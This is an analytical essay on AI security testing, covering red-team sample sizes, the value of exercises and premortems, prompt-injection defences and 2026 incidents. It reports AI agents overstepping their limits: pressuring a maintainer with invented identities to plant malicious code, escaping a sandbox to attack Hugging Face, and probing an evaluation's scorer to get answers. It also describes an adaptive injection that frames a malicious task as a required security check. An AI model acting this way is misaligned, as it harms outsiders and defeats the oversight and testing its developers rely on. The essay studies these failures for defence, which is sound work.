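A red team that finds nothing has to say how hard it looked. Let p be the probability that a failure occurs in one trial. As with system-years without an incident, the chance of n independent trials without the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1% of trials, a team that runs 100 trials has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing it at least once, so more than a third of such teams would miss it. With 300 trials, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In general, a team needs about 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs with probability p, which is the rule of three in reverse.

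Rare failures take many trials to find. If an attack email succeeds 0.1% of the time, a red team that sends 300 has only about a 26% chance of seeing the failure, and it needs to send about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Yet an attacker who sent 10,000 could expect about ten successes.

The testers must also recognise the failure when it happens. If an automated checker detects only half of the leaks, a leak that occurs in 1% of trials is detected in only 0.5% of them, and 300 trials have about a 78% chance of finding it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that language models are unreliable judges of outputs in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so the drop in detection could be substantial.

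The weakest assumption is that trials are independent. Suppose testers have ten ideas for hiding instructions in a PDF. One works in 10% of attempts and the other nine never work, but the testers don't know which one works. A trial with an idea chosen at random succeeds 1% of the time. If the testers choose at random again for every trial, they have about a 95% chance of finding the failure in 300 trials, as the formula predicts. But if they choose one idea and write 300 versions of it, there is a 90% chance that they chose an idea that never works and all 300 trials will fail.

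A red team can narrow its search without planning to. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Automation may make this worse, since software can produce thousands of variations on one prompt in an afternoon. Red teams should therefore report how many different ideas they tried as well as how many trials they ran.

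### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents played the attackers, so this was a test of ability rather than an ordinary red-team exercise. AISI gave them live internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most they could do.

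AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

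In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) contrasts this with the breakouts during developers' own evaluations. AISI had not anticipated that the agents would use the connection to deceive strangers.

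The table isn't enough to estimate a rate for any of the models. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single line of activity. The absence of incidents in the other five models is weak evidence too, because each had only about nine runs. A model that behaved this way in one run out of five would still complete nine independent runs without incident about 13% of the time.

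The conditions may have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. But agents also went beyond their scope in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. A human red team's rules of engagement would normally have included it.

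The test's threat model was also out of date. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. Sinha and colleagues had noted in 2025 that an agent acting against its developer's intentions resembles a dishonest insider, but judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk at the time. Less than a year later, an evaluator had to treat the models it was testing as a possible threat to other people.

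AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened its internet access controls, started monitoring evaluations as they run and changed how it designs them, and could resume most of its work.

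Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also retested the model in a simulation of the situation, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for reasons that did not hold up, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, which is a further reason to give little weight to the five clean records.

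Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original run. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, not to ordinary runs from the start. The replays are more informative than the original 122 runs for comparing models placed in the same position.

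Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation could be a simulation, because in the original incident the model reasoned that way about real people.

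## Whether exercises foresee real failures

Staff at AISI study dangerous behaviour by AI, yet they did not anticipate that their own agents would deceive strangers. An afternoon's war game might have raised the possibility, but people make four different claims about the value of exercises and often support one with evidence for another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence people tend to offer |
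|---|---|---|
| Exercises predict events | Dated forecasts that do better than those of similar people who skipped the exercise | A resemblance that somebody noticed after the event |
| Exercises widen the set of threats considered | More real threats than the same people would find in the same time by other means | A longer list |
| Exercises expose gaps in a plan | A gap that someone then confirms in the real organisation | Participants' opinion that the discussion was useful |
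| Exercises train people | Better performance in a later emergency than similar people without the exercise | Participants' greater confidence |

If the email firm discovers in an exercise that nobody on duty at weekends can switch off the assistant, it has found a real gap, even if no rival ever sends a malicious PDF. Some exercises achieve none of the four. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed for the news site IT Brew, says organisers without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons, with no real measurable outcome". In the same article, Howard Foard of Booz Allen suggests a measurable aim, which is to have technical staff follow their written procedures and note every step they have to improvise.

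### Forecasting by role-play

The closest thing to a test of prediction comes from research on human conflicts. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting the outcomes of six real disputes. Participants picked each outcome from a list. People using only their own judgement were right 28% of the time. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide, were right 37% of the time. People who played the parties and acted out the dispute, with the decision they reached counted as their forecast, were right 64% of the time.

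Other researchers suggested that the disputes might have been unsuited to game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six because its parties did not interact. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

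| Dispute | Picking at random | Students' unaided judgement | Game theorists | Students' role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists want government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers disagree about investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
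| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight disputes. If it were no better than the game theorists' judgement, it would beat them every time in only about one in 256 such studies. Single role-plays were wrong 38% of the time, but the most common role-play outcome was right in seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. An organisation that relies on a single war game therefore loses much of the method's accuracy.

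These results surprised people. Before hearing them, 77 academics, students, managers and others had typically expected game theorists to be right half the time and role-players 40% of the time. Experience didn't help the experts. Experts with less than five years' experience were right in 38% of their forecasts, and the rest in 29%.

Green acknowledges that eight disputes are a small sample, and he found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models. The study may therefore be better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Scott Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that biases in the 2002 study had favoured game theory. But Armstrong is hardly neutral, since three of the disputes came from his own earlier research.

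For security, the more important limit is the list of options. In six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute had ended, so it always included something close to the right answer. The email firm has no such list of future attacks. Role-play might help the firm predict whether the model's provider would cooperate in an emergency, because the players can understand the interests of the people who would decide. It would help less in predicting how an intruder will get in.

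In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), experts who worked systematically from similar past conflicts also beat chance, though role-players did even better. The experts' method needs a stock of past cases, which AI security largely lacks. It is also unclear whether people can stand in for AI agents. A student can imagine being a nurse who wants higher pay more easily than being one of 1,200 agents trying to work out how a test is scored. Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 attack avoid this problem because the model plays itself.

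### Imagining that the failure has already happened

In a premortem, a team supposes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Much of the technique's reputation rests on an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, published in 1989. According to Collins's *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Yet Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem in 2007, wrote that such imagining "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

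The word "correctly" makes a large difference. Suppose the email assistant faces 20 real threats, and an analyst lists 10 threats, 8 of them real. A list 30% longer has 13. If the three additions are real, recall rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and precision from 0.80 to 0.85. If all three are imaginary, recall stays the same and precision falls to 0.62. The 1989 result is compatible with either outcome.

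Later experiments measured more than the number of reasons. Collins describes one from 2010 in which 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. Losing confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but the experiment doesn't show that people lose more confidence in bad plans than in good ones.

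The best support for the claim that exercises widen the set of threats people consider is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and recommend changes. Teams using a premortem found significantly more risks than teams that brainstormed, counting only risks that a panel of senior academics rated both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the historical case behind the scenario. This is close to a check against an independent list, though it covers only one project.

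In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) describes three studies and a pilot, run with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less overconfident, but they also put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more than the others to improve their results.

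These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so a team reviewing a plan may behave differently. Still, the email firm's staff could easily write a page about cunning rivals and unreliable providers without mentioning that they had given the assistant access to every customer's record.

### An exercise followed by a real emergency

Researchers can rarely see whether an exercise trained people, because a similar emergency seldom follows soon afterwards. Manchester in 2017 was an exception. On 22 March, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, spent a day discussing how they would handle about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, ambulance services and hospitals practised in real time for a suicide bombing and gun attack at the city's airport, with 187 simulated casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

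In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health staff, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their own training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the others, a difference that remains significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons. But the two groups rated their personal performance almost equally, at 4.06 and 3.94, and their ratings of their organisation's command and communications did not differ significantly.

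The exercises may have made people feel better prepared without improving what they did. The benefit may also have spread, because participants worked beside colleagues who hadn't taken part. One participant said these colleagues were glad to have someone there who knew what to do. If the benefit did spread, comparing the two groups would understate the effect.

In interviews, responders described specific changes. One had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries and was sure this had altered decisions on the night. Hospitals also knew in advance how many casualties to expect, because the city used a distribution plan that both exercises had tested. In the survey, 24 of the 28 respondents who had been in the real-time exercise said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 5 of the 13 who had been in the discussion. This only suggests that people learn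 more from a real-time exercise than from a discussion, because the groups were small and some people attended both.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence", which is too generous. The responders were judging themselves, and nobody compared treatment times or deaths with those in a city that had held no exercise. The exercises also did not predict the attack, although the scenario for one, held two months earlier, included a suicide bombing in the same city. The distribution plan would probably have been just as useful after a train crash.

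Reviews of the wider literature find little more evidence. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". The paper reviewed studies on how to design better exercises and found 15 that were suitable, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

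In a 2017 review led by Skryabina, the most commonly reported benefits for organisations included finding gaps in plans, but few studies tracked the effects in a real emergency. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, however, participants rated exercises lowest for identifying key gaps. Countries that had held joint exercises nevertheless said these had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

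Cybersecurity seems to have even less evidence of this kind. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature for computing teachers, who need to know what students learn rather than whether practice will help a firm during a break-in. Testing whether it helps would take something like the Manchester study, comparing several firms hit by the same attack after only some of them had rehearsed.

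### What players and organisers leave out

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run war games during the Cold War, remarked that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. The two analysts who had never heard of hidden instructions were in this position.

Schelling still thought games were useful. In a 1961 article quoted by Green, he wrote that no straightforward analysis would map all the routes and outcomes in a problem, but that games generate such complexities "in a fruitful and stimulating way". One player may notice a threat that another misses. In the drone war game, the Red team came up with 11 attacks that Blue had not anticipated. If five people each have a 20% chance of thinking of a threat, independently of one another, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. But if they all learned from the same checklist, the chance may be little better than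 20%. Inviting someone with a different background may therefore help more than adding an hour to the exercise.

Organisers write their own beliefs into a scenario. RAND, for example, assumed in its games that hostile messages about AI would work on the American public. An assumption like this does little harm in an exercise about how officials would respond if the messages worked, but it becomes a problem when the final report presents it as a finding. Organisers could list their assumptions beforehand and rerun the exercise with the most doubtful one reversed.

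A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If an attack needs four steps and each has a 50% chance of succeeding given the ones before, the whole attack has only about a 6% chance of succeeding. Yet each added detail may make the story easier to picture. Familiarity can also make a scenario seem more likely. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* warns that people exaggerate how predictable future events are when they can find similar ones in the past. After July 2026, most players would probably consider a scenario about escaped agents likely, whatever its real probability.

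Defenders of exercises can reply that most teams are too confident in their plans, so a story that lowers their confidence does some good. The premortem experiments support this. The firm can use the story to test its plan and still take its probability estimate from another source.

Sponsors can overrule a result they dislike. The example critics usually cite is Millennium Challenge, a huge American military exercise in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force. By the usual account, he used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic eavesdropping and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next. Van Riper gave up his command and complained that they had scripted the outcome. The organisers replied that thousands of troops were there to test new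 methods and could not do so if the exercise ended almost at once.

Restoring the fleet made sense for training the troops, but a victory under the new restrictions could not show that the American plan would work against an unrestricted opponent. An organiser who restarts an exercise should report the first result separately, along with every rule that changed.

A sponsor can also ignore the result. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of competing generators to see how a new market would work. According to Green, the players' behaviour was so different from what the executives expected that they disregarded it. One of the company's managers later said that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". He was speaking with hindsight, and companies whose role-plays were wrong have less reason to report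 them.

### Scoring the American exercise of June 2024

CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024, as MeriTalk reported, so its main elements can be compared with what later became public. CISA designed the exercise to improve information sharing, so a low score for prediction would not make it a failure. The table lists two scores for each element, a strict one and the one an enthusiastic organiser might give.

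| Main element | Closest later event | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filter | Malware containing instructions meant to fool AI malware detectors, June 2025 | Not yet seen | Hit |
| Counterfeit model that someone downloads | Models containing malware on Hugging Face, February 2025 | Partial hit | Hit |
| Officials who arrive without knowing the history | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026, which OpenAI traced to its own agents a week after it ended | Can't be scored without knowing what officials were told | Hit |
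| Attacks that never become public | Break-ins by Anthropic's models, which began in April 2026 and became public in July | Can't be scored, because a confirmed case would be public | Hit |

The same exercise gets either one partial hit or four out of four, depending on how it is scored. An element marked "not yet seen" may still be correct, since someone may have poisoned a filter without anybody noticing. A hit wouldn't prove much foresight either, because criminals had been planting malicious packages in ordinary software libraries for years, which made malicious models easy to expect.

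A fair score must also count the events that the exercise missed. Nine of the eleven real ATLAS incidents described earlier are dated after the exercise. The espionage campaign that used Claude, the attack on Hugging Face, the break-ins by Anthropic's models and the deception by AISI's agents bring the total to 13. The exercise missed 12 of these on the strict reading and nine on the generous one. The misses include malware that gets its commands from a language model and the use of stolen logins to make harmful images.

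The generous reading also counts a miss, the attack on Hugging Face, as a hit because officials might have arrived late. None of the main elements involved AI agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. The count of 13 depends on which incidents became public and which ones MITRE included, so another list would give a somewhat different score.

### Why matches chosen afterwards inflate the score

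The more incidents there are to search, the easier it is to find one that matches a scenario. Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance of resembling any one incident closely enough that someone would call it a match. With 13 independent incidents, the chance of at least one match is about 49%. Searching all 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database would give a 75% chance of a match even if the chance for each one were only 0.1%.

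Memory makes the problem worse. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) recounts a study by Fischhoff and Beyth in which people estimated the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked after the trip to recall their estimates, people who had thought the meeting unlikely tended to remember having thought it likely. Fischhoff and Beyth also found that people tend to give an event a higher probability once they know it has happened. *Hindsight Bias* (2012) attributes such errors partly to selective recall, in which people remember what fits the outcome. After the attack on Hugging Face, someone who had attended an exercise two years earlier might sincerely but wrongly remember hearing a warning about agents there.

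### Registering scenarios in advance

A fair test would fix the predictions and the rules before anyone knew the outcome.

1. The organisers divide similar participants into two groups at random. One does the exercise, and the other spends the same time listing threats from the same briefing.
2. Each group writes specific predictions with a deadline and a probability. "Attackers will target AI supply chains" is too vague. "By the end of 2027, a company will publicly report that someone poisoned a filter it was using" is specific enough to check.
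3. An independent body stores the predictions, the rules for deciding what counts as a match and the list of sources to consult.
4. After the deadline, judges who don't know which group wrote each prediction decide whether it came true.
5. The judges also list the serious incidents that each group failed to predict.

The Brier score is one way to grade the probabilities. For each prediction, the judges subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the result. They then average the squares, and a lower score is better. A prediction of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so an exercise must score below 0.25 for its forecasts to be useful.

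One exercise would not generate enough predictions. If 30% of the exercise group's predictions came true and 15% of the other group's did, each group would need about 120 independent predictions for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. CISA or MITRE could pool predictions from many organisations, but predictions about the same model or supplier would not be independent, so the total would have to be higher.

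If a company hid an event, an accurate prediction of it would be scored as wrong. The judges could reduce this problem if they had access to confidential records like those in MITRE's sharing scheme. A prediction may also look wrong because the firm acted on it. If the email firm predicts the theft and restricts the assistant's access, the theft won't happen. The judges should therefore score predictions about the whole industry, where one firm's fixes make little difference.

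The claim that exercises expose gaps is much easier to check. The email firm could phone whoever is on duty on a Saturday morning and ask them to switch off the assistant.

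## Whether immature threat modelling is what limits AI security

Finding a gap makes a firm safer only if the gap was open because the firm didn't know about it. The email firm may already know that its assistant is exposed and still lack a working defence, the staff to run one, or the willingness to delay a launch.

The claim that immature threat modelling limits AI security depends on four premises:

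1. Defenders protect mainly against the threats they have identified.
2. Present practice misses or misranks important threats to AI systems.
3. Better threat models would have changed what defenders did.
4. Those changes would have prevented substantial harm.

Two companies whose models broke into other organisations in 2026 have come close to arguing that immature threat modelling is what limits AI security. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI writes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and calls this the incident's central implication for threat models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that "we need to change how we model such threats". Neither company claims that threat modelling was the only thing that went wrong.

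### Which premises have evidence

Defenders mostly protect against what they have identified. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features. The effort addressed two dangers Anthropic had identified, well-resourced attackers and its own growing use of agents, but it missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", where models were getting out. Some precautions, however, stop attacks that nobody has listed. In the same effort, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which hinders unfamiliar attacks as much as familiar ones.

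The second premise has the best evidence, at least for missed threats. Three threat modelling methods for AI systems missed excessive agency in the same email system, and students using STRIDE found about a third of the threats in STRIDE's catalogue. There is less evidence of misranking, because a correct ranking would need incident rates that nobody has.

It is less certain that better threat models change what defenders do. The New York field study traced new defences to employees' threat models, but it had no comparison group. Knowing about a threat also doesn't guarantee protection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had identified the threat of a model helping someone build a biological weapon and had built filters to prevent it, but didn't run them on these chats for eleven months.

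The last premise is mostly an assumption. An attacker who finds one route closed may take the next easiest. The known harm in 2026 was also limited, so much of the argument depends on what similar agents might do next time.

Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41% (0.8⁴).

### Two meanings of "limits"

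If threat modelling is the one binding constraint, improving anything else makes no difference until the threat models improve. If it is a contributing cause, better threat models would help, but so would other things. A simple formula separates the two:

P(attack stopped) = P(threat named) × P(effective control exists, if named) × P(control works on the day, if it exists)

The last term covers whether the control is switched on and whether anyone responds to an alarm. Suppose the three probabilities have the invented values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, so the defenders stop 27% of attacks. Perfect threat models would raise this to 30%, and perfect operation to 45%. If the system is so new that defenders name only 20% of threats, and the other two probabilities stay the same, they stop 6% of attacks. Perfect threat models would then raise this to 30%, and perfect operation to 10%.

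Threat modelling is strictly the binding constraint only when the chance of naming the threat is zero. The formula also slightly overstates the importance of threat modelling because it ignores general precautions, which can stop threats that nobody has named.

### Known threats without a reliable defence

Prompt injection is one threat that specialists have named but still can't reliably stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

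The difference was how hard the attacker tried. Earlier tests mostly used fixed lists of known malicious prompts or generic automated attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence. A program proposes text, scores the protected model's response, and uses the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

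Two of the defences are cheap enough that the email firm might use them. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time in AgentDojo, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. People in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a security check that the model had to complete before it could help the user, and repeating the user's request doesn't protect against that.

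These figures apply to a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power and chose not to study how much effort a break-in takes. Their attacks search for wording that works, so 95% is not the chance that a single email from the rival would succeed. They also tested each defence on its own, on models that are now at least a year old. Still, the competition suggests that an attacker with ingenuity and patience can manage without plentiful computing power.

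Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the developers almost certainly know about the problem. If no defence works, putting prompt injection at the top of its threat model would not make the email firm any safer.

That conclusion follows only if the defence has to be in the model. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own record closes the rival's easiest route, even if the model gets no better at spotting malicious text. A good threat model would lead the firm to that restriction. This argument is weaker for an assistant that needs broad access, such as one that answers questions about all of a company's files. Its owner may have to choose between accepting the risk and doing without the assistant.

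### Basic security, scarce staff and speed

*What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) blames a gap between AI's rapid growth and weak infrastructure. Its examples are a misconfigured system that exposed nearly 3,000 internal files, an update that accidentally included source code, and a mistaken mass copyright takedown. The takedown isn't really a security failure, and all three examples come from one company. The summer's incidents are better evidence. Anthropic reported in July that Claude got into real organisations through weak passwords and pages that required no login. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

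But OpenAI's agents also exploited flaws in a software package that were unknown to its developer, so no patch existed. Advice to "do the basics" leaves open which systems a firm should start with. New York's cyber command met the applicable standards and still lacked multi-factor login on important accounts. Even so, neglect of the basics remains a serious rival explanation, particularly for the organisations that the models broke into.

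A shortage of skilled people may instead be what limits AI security, because threat modelling and defence both need the same few specialists. Dutch security staff interviewed by Verreydt and colleagues came close to this view when they said incident responders rarely had time for threat modelling sessions. Anthropic describes a similar shortage in checking its training environments, the tasks and software in which a model practises. A person had to decide on each environment that the automated review flagged, and by spring 2026 faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them.

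Yet Anthropic found 150 engineers for security once it put that work first. At a company of that size, a staff shortage partly reflects what managers have asked people to do. The email firm has no such reserve of engineers, so a shortage is a more convincing explanation for a small company.

Anthropic also states the argument about speed best. It warns of "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" between developers and wants a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. Its own experience supports this. It had been producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and when it froze changes to them for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

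The freeze also counts against the argument, because Anthropic did it without waiting for its competitors. Blaming competition is also convenient for a company because it spreads responsibility across the industry. Speed probably harms security mostly by leaving less time to check a sandbox or investigate an alarm, so its effect is hard to separate from the other explanations.

### Hugging Face and the system under test

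OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, but they could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted.

People had named parts of the threat beforehand. OpenAI designed the sandbox's controls partly to prevent unauthorised network traffic from models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had judged that agents inside four developers, including OpenAI, could plausibly start operating on a small scale without permission. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an OpenAI agent that planned to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests. The combination still surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators,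 who titled her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

An analyst drawing this sandbox as a data flow diagram might well treat the agent as a process to protect and look for attackers elsewhere. In a test of hacking ability, the agent belongs outside the trust boundary with the other potential attackers. Artifactory then looks much more dangerous, because the agents shared a login and could leave files there, which connected agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another. It could also fetch material from the internet, which gave the agents a way out of the sandbox. An analyst using STRIDE would have reason to ask about both risks, but without hindsight might not have looked beyond the sandbox itself.

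The attacker's skill is harder to model. To use RAND's grades, defenders have to specify what an attacker can do, but OpenAI was running the test to find that out. Evaluators therefore need a sandbox that would contain a more capable model than the one they expect.

A threat model also needs to consider what an agent will do when it can't succeed. OpenAI found that the 198 ExploitGym tasks (22%) that no model has ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They held back because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them, though as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. They attacked Hugging Face largely for clues about the scorer, so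 a threat model that listed only "agents steal the answers" would have missed their main motive.

If the story ended there, it would support a strong version of the claim about threat modelling. But OpenAI's own chronology includes several warnings:

- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access.
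- **27 June:** A monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a search for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new research jobs and blocked the routes it knew about.
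- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Just after midnight the next morning, agents were on the internet again.

Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says its significance was still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both emphasise this part of the story. The chronology comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's response. The account is probably reliable on what staff missed, since it embarrasses the company that published it.

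The July repair is the best evidence that threat modelling mattered. OpenAI treated the break-in as a set of flaws and closed them, but the same agents were attacking again within two days. An analyst who had listed the agents as adversaries would have expected them to look for another route, and might have read the June alert as a reason to stop the run. But OpenAI could have stopped it in June without a better threat model, because staff had already traced the intrusion and only a more cautious decision was needed. The case suggests that immature threat modelling contributed to the failure but was not the main limit on security.

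If every ignored alarm counts as immature threat modelling, the stronger claim can hardly be false, and a company can't use it to decide whether to hire analysts or give its on-call staff clearer orders. The claim could be defended this way because threat modelling maturity, as defined earlier, includes influence on decisions and correction by experience, and OpenAI's practice fell short on both.

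Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had never before handled an intrusion driven from start to finish by an AI agent. The individual steps of the attack were more familiar. Agents used leaked logins, uploaded files that exposed a server's secrets, and then widened their access. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company then closed the vulnerable routes, replaced the stolen credentials and improved its detection. Those repairs would also make sense against a human intruder.

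### The misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet, because the company and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access and the test machines were online. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the hidden data it had to retrieve.

The intended control was isolation, which is meant to keep a model away from real systems. So somebody had identified at least the general threat, and an effective control was available. It failed because nobody checked that it was on. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on this single layer, and says in a later assessment that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

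Threat modelling helps to explain why nobody checked, although this looks like a simple operational failure. Anthropic says a test range full of fictional companies may appear low-risk because nothing in it is real. Its analysts were considering what an agent could damage inside the range, but the danger was that the agent had a way out.

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's incident is some of the best available evidence that naming a threat changes behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 evaluation runs for anything similar. By the following day, it had found three incidents. The evidence had been in its own records for months before the disclosure gave it a reason to look.

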